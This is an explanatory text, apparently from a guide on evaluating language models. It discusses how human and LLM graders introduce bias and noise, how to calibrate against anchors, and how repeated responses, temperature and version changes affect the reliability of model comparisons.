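Once the rubric is finished, the grader in the invented study has sixty responses to score. Scoring all ten of Model A's responses before moving on to Model B is the simplest method, but it means that nearly every weakness of human marking can be mistaken for a difference between models.

Hiding the model names can reduce bias in the marking. The author believes that newer models do better, and a grader who knows which response came from Model F may read it more generously. In an experiment by Bull and Stevens (1979), 72 raters, mostly teachers, assessed the same essay with a photograph of its supposed writer attached. The writer's attractiveness affected the rating when the photograph showed a woman, but not when it showed a man. This is only indirect evidence about the names of AI models, but hiding them takes almost no effort.

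A short program can replace each model's name with a random code and delete phrases in which a model identifies itself. The codes should change with every prompt, because otherwise the grader will soon form an opinion of "model 4". The grader may still recognize a model by its style, or remember a response from having collected it. After scoring is finished, the grader can test the blinding by guessing which model wrote each response. Pure guessing would be right about ten times in sixty, so thirty correct guesses would mean that the blinding had largely failed.

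A halo effect occurs when one striking quality affects the grader's judgment of others. Markham (1976) had 81 teachers and student teachers rate paragraphs that varied in content and handwriting, and neat handwriting raised the scores regardless of content. Headings, bold type and bullet points may have the same effect in LLM responses. If the rubric doesn't mention formatting, the grader can read all the responses as plain text. Length is harder to hide, and Stewart and Grobe (1979) found that it was one of the main influences on the teachers they studied, so the rubric should specify whether extra material earns anything.

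When a grader reads ten responses from the same model in a row, an excellent first response can improve their impression of the other nine. Marking all six responses to one prompt before starting the next prevents this, and the grader has to keep only one set of anchors in mind at a time.

It also protects the comparison from drift, a gradual change in the grader's severity. The evidence on drift is mixed. Meadows and Billington describe several studies that found little or none, including one in which most judges kept their own level of leniency over ten years despite regular retraining. But Coffman and Kurfman (1968) found that markers of history papers were stricter on the second day than on the first. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed sixteen examiners of writing for a week, and ten were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

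Suppose the grader in the invented study becomes steadily more lenient, by half a point over the sixty responses. Marking the models in order of release would raise Model F's average by 0.42 points relative to Model A's, more than half of the 0.8-point gap between them. If the grader instead marks all six responses to one prompt before starting the next, those responses are at most five places apart, and the drift can add at most 0.04 points to the difference between any two of them. The drift then makes later prompts look easier, which affects all six models almost equally.

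**Shuffling the order within each prompt.** A response looks better when it follows a bad one. Hales and Tokar (1975) had student teachers mark two average essays, which scored significantly lower after five good essays than after five poor ones. Spear (1997) found the same effect when practicing teachers marked science reports, and two contrasting reports were enough to produce it.

Trying to resist the effect doesn't seem to remove it. In a series of experiments, Hughes and colleagues tried, in turn, separate marks for style, ideas and grammar, explicit warnings about the effect, sorting the essays into rough groups first, and model essays for comparison. The effect persisted every time. Shuffling the responses doesn't remove it either, but it stops the effect from always favoring the same model. If the grader read the responses to all ten prompts in the order A to F, Model D would follow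 Model C, the weakest of the six, every time. With a new random order for each prompt, this would happen about 1.7 times on average.

Contrast effects may be strongest at the start, before the grader's standard has settled. So it's worth marking a few practice responses first and leaving them out of the results, although Spear doubted that reading several pieces in advance is enough.

The author can check whether the grader drifted, which none of these steps shows, by mixing some early responses back in near the end, with new codes and without the old scores. Congdon and McQueen used this method when they had examiners re-mark scripts from the first day.

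Six repeats would add half an hour to the five hours of grading. With a re-grade noise of 0.10, the average change across the six would have a standard error of 0.18. The check would therefore detect a shift of half a point but could miss one of 0.2. Repeats from several prompts are harder to recognize than a complete set from the first prompt.

### How steady one person is

Most studies of marking compare different people, so they give little evidence of whether one person would give the same score twice. Meadows and Billington describe an exception, a study by White (1984) at California State University. The university hid two essays in a very large batch and had the same readers score them a year apart on a six-point scale. Only 20% of the second scores matched the first, 58% were within one point and 83% within two. The readers did only a little better than two rolls of a fair die, which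 would match 17% of the time, land within one point 44% of the time and within two 67%.

White's study covered only two essays over a whole year. A grader who finishes sixty responses in a weekend, with written anchors at hand, should be more consistent than the readers in that study. But those readers worked for a large testing program and presumably thought they were consistent, so a grader's confidence isn't a substitute for repeated scores.

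Studies of many graders also can't show how consistent each grader is. Brimi's teachers each scored the same essay once, so the range from 50 to 96 combines their severity, their opinions of the essay and their re-grade noise. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi acknowledges that the teachers' own views may have widened the range. A lone grader also brings such views to a contested prompt, and blinding can't remove their influence because the grader still has to read the response.

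### The case for one expert

A single grader applies one standard to everything, whereas several markers with different biases make the scores less reliable, as Meadows and Billington explain. If one grader scored Models A to C and another scored D to F, the difference in their severity would affect every comparison between the two groups. The variance component for severity is 0.15 per grader, so this difference would add a variance of 0.30 to each comparison. That is a typical error of 0.55 points, compared with a gap of 0.8 between the best-known pair, A and F. A single grader avoids this problem, and so do two graders who both score everything or who divide the prompts instead of the models.

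The author's other advantage is knowing the subject. For the biology questions, Dev and colleagues also had three research assistants grade with the experts' rubric. The assistants had taken no biology beyond an introductory college course, and their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 19% of the scale. GPT-4.1 came at least as close to the experts. Dev and colleagues recommend using models to replace or supplement nonexpert graders in large evaluations. An author who is the only available expert on a subject may therefore gain little from recruiting an untrained friend.

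Experts may also grade more consistently. Myford (1991) had experts, theater enthusiasts and novices judge students' dramatic performances over a month. The enthusiasts' severity changed nearly twice as much as the experts', and the novices' changed nearly twice as much as the enthusiasts'. Diederich's readers agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with other readers in their own field.

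Experts still grade by different standards, as the six spine surgeons who rated answers about scoliosis did. An expert who values brevity will mark down a wordy model on all ten prompts, and neither hiding the model names nor grading the answers again will reveal that another expert would have ranked the model higher.

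## Using one language model as the only grader

A language model can grade the invented study's sixty responses in minutes and then grade them all again. If the scores barely change, the author may take this as a sign that the grader is good. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), which tested models on a spacecraft trajectory problem, chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as its grader partly because the model's scores were consistent when it graded twenty of GPT-5's solutions five times each.

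A grader that marks too strictly or gives extra credit for length will do so in every run, so re-running it shows only the re-grade noise. In the invented study, this noise contributes 0.01 to the full error variance of 0.31 for one model's average score, so even unlimited re-grading would lower the standard error only from 0.56 to 0.55.

A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They sent it a sample of requests twice, minutes apart, and got identical verdicts and probabilities. But when the Decider rated whole dialogues, its rating matched the human raters' rounded average only 41% of the time. Individual raters matched the average of the other raters 65% of the time.

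The more consistent of two graders can be the less accurate one. Tiwari compared two small, old models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA repeated its exact score more often (97.3% of the time, against 92.3% for Qwen), but its scores were further from those people gave, with an average gap of 28 points out of 100, against 19 for Qwen.

### An audit of twelve graders

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited language models the way testing researchers audit human markers. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored every essay. The twelfth had become unavailable partway through the audit. Each model scored each of its essays at least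 three times, at temperature 0.7. The audit took about 110,000 requests and cost about $460.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit by writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The only evidence of the pre-registration date is the author's own records, but the paper prominently reports that several of the hypotheses failed.

The models differed widely in severity. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves it unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, but Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average. If a study reports only its grader's correlation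 with human scores, readers can't tell whether an average of 3.7 would have been 3.2 or 4.2 with another grader.

Trained human raters differed much less than the models did. On the English essays, the two raters' averages were about 1% of the score range apart, while the highest and lowest model averages were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven graders can be expected to span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

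A model's severity depends on the instructions, so an author can't look it up in someone else's study. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the models stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to strict (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also made some models much stricter and others more lenient.

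Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which graders agreed best with people. Some graders with adjacent ranks swapped places, but chance could explain each swap. The test could detect only large changes, so smaller ones remain possible.

The audit also tested for halo effects among the five scores that a model gave each essay. Sunkavalli regards it as an open question how models compare with trained people on this. The planned test suggested that models show at least as much halo, but it compared models' scores on Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones. When models and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two people. Scoring each trait in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the cheaper models, so it is a simple precaution for anyone whose rubric has several traits.

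### How much of the error repetition can remove

For the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli estimated these variance components:

| Source | Closest term in the invented study | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | Prompt | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | Differences among responses to a prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Grader | Severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader by topic | Part of grader-by-response | 245 | 1.0% |
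| Grader by essay | Grader-by-response | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated run | Re-grade noise | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The last four rows come from the grading and add up to 9,641. A single score from one of these models is typically about 98 points away from the average score that many such models would give. Averaging endless runs of the same model would remove only the last row and reduce this to 88 points. The percentages depend on which essays Sunkavalli sampled, but rerunning the same model clearly can't remove most of the grading error.

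The graders look reliable by the usual standard, though. If a researcher treats the grader as fixed and counts only re-grade noise as error, nine of the twelve models have a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single run, and the other three need two.

Sunkavalli also hypothesized that the models would match the accuracy of a second trained person. The benchmark for each of the four sets of English essays was the typical gap between the two human raters. The best model's error was 4% smaller than the benchmark on one set and 33%, 35% and 88% larger on the other three. Sunkavalli counts this as a failure because the models did worse than the benchmark on most of the sets.

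The audit graded student essays, so its figures may not apply to LLM responses. Essays by teenagers vary widely in quality, while responses from six good models may be nearly equal, which makes a grader's quirks matter more. No grader had written any of the essays, so the audit couldn't test whether models favor their own work. The models also had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring, and stronger models have since come out. But correlation doesn't measure severity for any grader, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

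### Why consistency looks high in some studies and low in others

Language models look far less consistent in *Rating Roulette* than in Tiwari's study. Three models with freely available weights each graded the same material three times. One test was MT-Bench, in which the grader reads two chatbots' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie.

The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

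Part of the contrast with Tiwari comes from the choice of statistic. Tiwari's 97.3% is the share of responses with identical scores, uncorrected for chance agreement. If a grader passes 95% of responses, two runs that assign those passes at random will agree about 90% of the time. Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for 61% of the comparisons, so even without that correction it was much less consistent than Tiwari's graders.

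Researchers also choose whether to report the consistency of one grading run or of an average over several. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, the same hundred scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five. The higher figure is relevant only if the study then grades every response five times and averages the scores.

The models in *Rating Roulette* were more consistent when judging whether a summary contradicted its source than when comparing two whole conversations. Qwen3's alpha was 0.79 for the summaries and 0.56 for the conversations, while Llama's was 0.33 and 0.27. Comparing conversations is a vaguer task, and it also allowed three answers instead of two. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency. A finer scale leaves more room for small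 changes, but Tiwari's graders rarely changed their scores on a 101-point scale, so the number of options alone doesn't determine consistency.

Newer models mostly did better in *Rating Roulette*, although the oldest, Llama 3.1, was more than twice the size of Qwen3. *Rating Roulette* tested three models, all at temperature 0.6, and did not include the leading commercial ones. In Sunkavalli's audit, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, but no model's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000. A lower temperature makes a grader look more reliable but barely changes how severely it scores.

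*Rating Roulette* warns that turning off random sampling makes graders less accurate. The evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than it typically varied between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Repetition can therefore help a noisy grader somewhat by averaging out the noise. It helps less when the runs make the same mistakes, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

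### Disagreement between models

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared noise within one grader to disagreement between graders on a benchmark of German public-sector tasks scored from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini scored each sampled response ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Its scores for the same response still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 depending on the quality it was scoring. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored the same responses, the standard deviation between them was 0.100 to 0.221. This was two to four times as large as the standard deviation within GPT-4o mini, or about 5 to 17 times as large in variance.

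These graders differed in more than severity. A grader that was only stricter would still rank the responses in the same order, but their rankings agreed no better than their scores. This was partly because they applied the criteria differently. When scoring whether a response was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. An author could settle that particular question in the rubric, but only after noticing the disagreement.

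Agreement between models isn't good evidence of accuracy either, because models may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model of the same type as the Decider. Three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed among themselves in most of these cases, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

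Graders can also agree when the scale works badly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The models agreed well on a five-level question about violence, with an alpha of 0.76. But reaching a higher level didn't consistently take a more hateful comment, so averaging the scores as if the levels were equally spaced would be misleading.

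### Favoring its own responses

If the grader is one of the six models in the study, or closely related to one, it may favor that model's responses. This bias, called self-preference, is a case of the grader-by-model effect, so it doesn't cancel out when the author compares models.

A grader can favor its own responses even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested graders on criteria that a computer program can check. When a response failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

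Hiding the models' names also does little to reduce a grader's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. Graders also favored other models from their own family by about the same amount.

Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference, but with only forty responses from each grader's own model, they could have missed a modest bias. The safest choice is a grader from a developer whose models aren't in the study.

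### When the grader changes

A human grader's standards may drift over a weekend. A language model's can change overnight, when the company that runs it replaces one version with another. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and the average score shifted by more than chance could explain in all five:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
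|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale, which would be about half a point on a 1 to 5 scale. Model F's lead over Model E in the invented study is also about half a point. If the author graded Models A to E with one version of a grader and Model F with an updated version, the update alone could create or erase that lead.

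Updates also changed agreement with people in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that they would change only severity. An author who tracks only agreement may therefore notice an update, but won't learn whether the new version is stricter or by how much.

These comparisons used models on a company's servers, so the software around the model could have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided much of this problem by using fixed copies of models with freely available weights. They had older and newer versions of three models score research proposals in machine learning, and the versions changed in different ways:

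- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Subtracting a constant corrects most of a change like this.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on some proposals and more lenient on others, depending on their quality. No single constant can correct this. When a new version also changes the order of the proposals, no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order.
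- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, but the scores had become almost useless for telling proposals apart. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed.

Mistral's failure persisted at different temperatures, so re-running the grader wouldn't have exposed it. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score looks very consistent. The failure also depended on the task, because the same version could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

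A newer or larger grader isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 graders of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax, and found a robust improvement only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

### Calibrating against human scores

To estimate a grader's severity, an author needs anchor responses, which a person has also scored. (These differ from the anchors in a rubric.) The simplest calibration is to average the grader's score minus the person's score over the anchor responses, then subtract that average from every score the grader gives.

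Sunkavalli tested the calibration on essays not used in it. Without calibration, a model's scores were typically 191 points away from the human ones. Ten anchors reduced the error to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160. Rescaling the scores as well as shifting them reduced it to 154, though with so few anchors this may not be a real improvement. Matching the whole distribution of scores gave a larger error, 178.

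Most of the error remained because the models disagreed with people about individual essays, and a constant correction can't fix that. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, since the collection has only one score per ENEM essay and no record of who gave it.

The remaining error matters most for decisions about single responses. Suppose the pass mark is 600 points. Judged against the human scores, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with a hundred anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

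A constant correction also fails if the grader's severity depends on the quality of the response. On the ENEM essays, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artifact, because an essay with an extremely low human score was often scored too low by chance, and a second grader will tend to score it higher. Sunkavalli avoided the artifact on the English essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other person's. The same pattern appeared in two of the four sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the last. If an LLM grader marks down the best responses in this way, it will understate the best model's lead.

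### Setting up a single model grader

The author should use a dated version of the grader where the provider offers one, or download a model with freely available weights, because a general product name may refer to a different model next month. It's best to grade all sixty responses with the same version, instructions and settings within a short period, and to publish these details with the date. Using a dated version doesn't guarantee future access. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account during the audit.

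It helps to keep an anchor set of responses that a person also scores, without seeing the language model's scores. In the invented study, this set could contain thirty responses, five from each model and three to each prompt. If the study's variance components apply to both the person and the language model, the difference between their scores for one response has a variance of 0.50 from grader-by-response effects and re-grade noise. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.13 points with thirty anchors, or 0.22 with ten.

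Thirty anchors are too few to show whether the grader favors a particular model. With five anchors per model, the standard error of each model's difference is 0.32, as large as the typical difference in leanings between two graders. Grading thirty anchors at five minutes each also takes two and a half hours, half the time needed to grade all sixty responses by hand. A language model therefore saves little expert time in a study of this size, but it saves more if the author adds prompts or responses.

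**The anchors should be re-scored after any change to the grader**, such as a new version, a new provider or a reworded instruction. The anchor texts and their human scores stay the same, so a shift larger than the normal variation between repeat gradings must come from the grader or its setup. Li (2026) used this principle in *Who Drifted* to separate changes in a product from changes in its grader. The method detected a switch between Gemini versions in all sixty test runs.

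In Sunkavalli's data, twenty anchors were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about a hundred. The author should compare the old and new scores response by response, and check their order and spread as well as their average. If only the average has moved, recalibrating is enough. If the order has changed, the author needs to regrade all the responses with the new version. If nearly every anchor gets the same score, the author needs different instructions or a different grader.

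Deciding in advance when to check is also important. Li found that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

A claim such as "Model F averages 3.7" requires calibration to correct for the grader's constant offset, as does any pass mark, but comparisons between models don't. Calibrated scores reflect the severity of the person who scored the anchors. If that person is stricter than most experts, the calibrated averages will be too low by the difference.

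## What one response per prompt leaves out

Even a perfect grader can score only the response the model happened to give. How much this matters depends on what the author wants to claim.

### These ten prompts or prompts like them

Most studies, including the invented one, are about a general kind of prompt. A few are only about the exact prompts they test, for example when a clinic plans to send a model the same ten questions every day.

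Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both cases. The score on prompt *i* is *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ. Here *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would earn if it answered that prompt over and over, and *ε*ᵢ is how far this particular response's score lies from that average. For *n* prompts with one response each, the variance of the model's average score is:

(variance of *x* + average variance of *ε*) / *n*

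For a claim about the same *n* prompts, the variance of *x* drops out, because asking again wouldn't change the prompts.

In the invented study, the variance of *x* is 0.60, the sum of the prompt and model-by-prompt components. The variance of *ε* is 0.50, half from response noise and half from the grader-by-response effect and re-grade noise, which are also new for every response. The standard error of a model's average is √(0.50/10), or 0.22, if the average is meant to describe only these ten prompts, and √(1.10/10), or 0.33, the visible standard error, if it is meant to describe prompts of this kind. Neither figure includes the grader's severity and leanings.

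One response per prompt shows only the total of the two variances, 1.10. Suppose a model scores 5 on five prompts and 1 on the other five. These scores could come from a model that is excellent on some topics and useless on others, or from one that answers every prompt well half the time, at random. Users could learn when to trust the first model but not the second. A second response to each prompt would almost certainly tell these cases apart.

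### Asking each prompt again

If the model answers each prompt *K* times and the researcher averages the *K* scores, the variance becomes:

(variance of *x* + average variance of *ε* / *K*) / *n*

Miller works through an example in which every response either passes or fails, and the model's chance of passing, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 on the hardest prompts to 1 on the easiest. The variance of *x* across prompts is 1/12. The variance of a single result on a given prompt is *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/6 over all the prompts. So two thirds of the total variance comes from random variation between responses to the same prompt. Using two responses per prompt instead of one removes a third of the total variance, using four removes half, and no number of responses can remove more than two thirds.

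The invented study has relatively more prompt noise, so extra responses help less:

| Responses per prompt | Variance left in the pass-or-fail example | Variance left in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 77% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% |
| 6 | 44% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 55% |

Using four responses per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error in the invented study from 0.33 to 0.27, but only from 0.56 to 0.52 when the grader's severity and leanings are included. Miller advises adding no more responses once the variance of *ε* divided by *K* is much smaller than the variance of *x*. Adding prompts reduces what both variances contribute to the standard error, so the choice between more prompts and more responses depends on what each costs.

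Collecting extra responses can also lead an author to understate the standard error. Four responses to each of ten prompts produce forty scores but only ten prompt effects. An author who applies the usual formula to all forty scores as if they were independent gets a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.27. The correct method is to average the four scores for each prompt and apply the formula to the ten averages.

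For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid response noise by reading the probability the model assigns to the right answer. That doesn't work for open-ended responses, because no single token determines whether a page of advice is good.

### Why temperature 0 is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove response noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A temperature of 0 also doesn't guarantee identical texts.

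Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the more probable answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. This removes the response noise but triples the variance of *x*, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. Extra responses could remove up to two thirds of that variance at temperature 1, but none of it at temperature 0.

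A lower temperature can also change the average score. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, it gets 67% of them right at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it gets 75% right, because it correctly answers exactly those questions where its chance was above one half. A study at temperature 0 would then overstate how well the model does for people who use it at temperature 1.

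Similarly, an open-ended response at temperature 0 may be better or worse than what the model usually writes for that prompt, and asking again would return much the same text. Using temperature 0 would then replace a random error, which averages out, with a fixed error that remains.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when comparing models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, response noise was larger than prompt noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2. Total noise was similar at both temperatures.

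### Why extra responses help comparisons most

Wang measured response noise and prompt noise (called "prediction noise" and "data noise" in the paper) for many pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers. When two models answered the same questions, response noise was typically larger than prompt noise.

This happens because the difficulty of a shared question largely cancels in a comparison. Response noise adds up because the models generate their responses independently, so one may produce an unusually good response to a question where the other produces an unusually bad one.

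In the invented study, comparing two models cancels the prompt component of 0.40. The remaining variance for each prompt is twice the model-by-prompt component, or 0.40, plus twice the variance of *ε*, or 1.00. Unlimited responses could therefore remove 71% of the variance in a comparison, but only 45% of the variance in one model's average. These percentages exclude the grader's bias toward particular models, which extra responses don't reduce.

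HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, shows how much the two steps can achieve together. Wang considers models that solve about half of the problems and calculates how large a gap between two of them has to be before it is significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Two separate averages, one response per problem | 11 points |
| Two separate averages, many responses per problem | 8 points |
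| Differences problem by problem, one response each | 8 points |
| Differences problem by problem, many responses each | 2 to 4 points |

Either step alone saves 3 points, and both together save 7 to 9.

Randomness in single responses matters most when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training methods that started from the same model, using 500 software repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from randomness in single responses. With one response per task, the gap between the methods was 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. Averaging over five successive versions from each training run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

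All these benchmarks have answers that are right or wrong, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of score. Rubric scores can vary less than pass/fail scores. Two responses of slightly different quality may both earn a 3, while a small calculation error can turn a pass into a fail.

Averages over many responses can also make trivial differences look important. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 61%, the gap will be statistically significant with enough responses, but hardly any user would notice it. Users also don't always need the average. In Wang's example, two models are right on 60% and 90% of their attempts at every question, but users who ask many times and take the most common answer will get the right one almost every time from either model. People who ask once get the average quality, so the average is the right measure for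 a study of what they receive.

### Response noise compared with re-grade noise

Shaik and colleagues measured both kinds of noise in their benchmark of questions about business documents. They asked each of three models the same 120 questions three times through the models' public chat websites. A panel of three language models then graded every response three times, deciding by majority vote whether it met each of about 45 criteria.

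| Model | Criteria met | Standard deviation between sets of responses | Standard deviation between gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

The standard deviation from response noise was 1.6 to 3.1 times that from re-grade noise. (The ratio is about 1.6 in the invented study, where the variances are 0.25 and 0.10.) Shaik and colleagues conclude that collecting more responses is better than re-grading the same ones. The standard deviations look small because each is for an average over 120 questions. With ten questions, they would be about three and a half times as large.

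The direction of this result is plausible, but the ratios are rough. When a standard deviation is estimated from three averages, the true value could be half or six times the estimate. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the spread of the run averages gave an imprecise estimate of response noise. Measuring the spread of the responses to each question and then averaging those spreads gave an estimate with about one five-hundredth of the variance. Weighting also affects the result, since Gemini's response noise rose from 0.37 to 0.91 points when Shaik and colleagues counted every question equally instead of every criterion.

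The re-grade noise was also measured with only one fixed panel. Its three members applied very different standards to the same responses. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that the responses met 63.5% of the criteria, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Using a different panel could therefore change a model's score by several points, while regrading with the same panel changed it by less than a fifth of a point. The result supports doing fewer repeat gradings with the same graders, but it doesn't support using fewer different graders. A single grader should also produce more re-grade noise than a majority vote of three.

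Shaik and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of ±1.11 points for GPT-5.5 and ±0.61 for Claude, and these intervals don't overlap. But each interval comes from three averages over the same 120 questions, so it doesn't include prompt noise. The intervals support the claim that GPT-5.5 does better on these questions, but it is much less clear that it does better on questions of this kind in general. Each model led in six of the benchmark's twelve industries, so a different mix of industries could have reversed their order.

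### A re-run curve that had to fall

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing how safely models behave. One language model, the auditor, plays a user and holds a short conversation with the model under test. Another, the judge, rates the transcript. The final score, from 0 to 100, is an average over a set of scenarios.

Gautam and colleagues ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times each to find out how many runs such a score needs. They then drew smaller groups from the ten runs and measured how far each group's average typically was from the average of all ten. For models with their safety training intact, the distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. They conclude that scores are stable to within about one point after ten runs.

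That conclusion doesn't follow, because the nine runs are among the ten whose average they are compared with. If the average of all ten runs is *m* and the run left out scored *y*, the average of the other nine is (10*m* − *y*)/9, which differs from *m* by (*m* − *y*)/9. The distance with nine runs is therefore exactly one ninth of the distance with one run (8.3/9 = 0.92), however noisy the scores are. If the same run could have been drawn more than once, the distance with nine runs would have been about 2.8 points.

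It is more useful to know how far a ten-run average typically lies from the average of infinitely many runs. Gautam and colleagues don't calculate this, but we can estimate it from their numbers. If the scores are roughly normal, a typical distance of 8.3 points from the ten-run average implies a standard deviation of about 11. A ten-run average then has a standard error of 11/√10, or about 3.5 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a 5-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

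This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the paper's appendix describes the 8.3 points as a distance for the score per scenario, while the main text refers only to the score. If the standard deviation of 11 applies to a single scenario, the ten-run average over eight scenarios has a standard error of only about 1.2 points. Other results in the appendix fit the larger estimate better. On four sets of Norwegian scenarios, the scores of seven models had standard deviations of 6 to 15 points from run to run.

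The paper's main comparison is more reliable because it used 36 scenarios. Standard deviations across runs were between 1.1 and 5.0 points, so the ten-run averages had standard errors of at most 1.6 points. Three of the four gaps between models of the same size were at least 6 points, too large for run-to-run noise to explain.

These figures combine response noise with variation from the auditor and the judge, because in every run the auditor writes new messages and the judge gives a new rating. A study that sends every model the same fixed prompts should have less spread.

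*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a similar mistake in its own analysis. Sarkar had language models list the rules and conditions in each prompt up to five times, and counted a result as stable once the average of the first few runs was close to the average of all the runs. By the last run the two averages are identical, so every result eventually passes. Of 98 combinations of model and prompt, 48 had passed only for that reason. Measuring stability with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number, avoids the problem.

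### Failures that one response misses

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving dangerous advice each time it answers any of the ten prompts. With one response per prompt, the chance that none of the responses contains dangerous advice is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With three responses per prompt, it falls to 0.9³⁰, or 4%.

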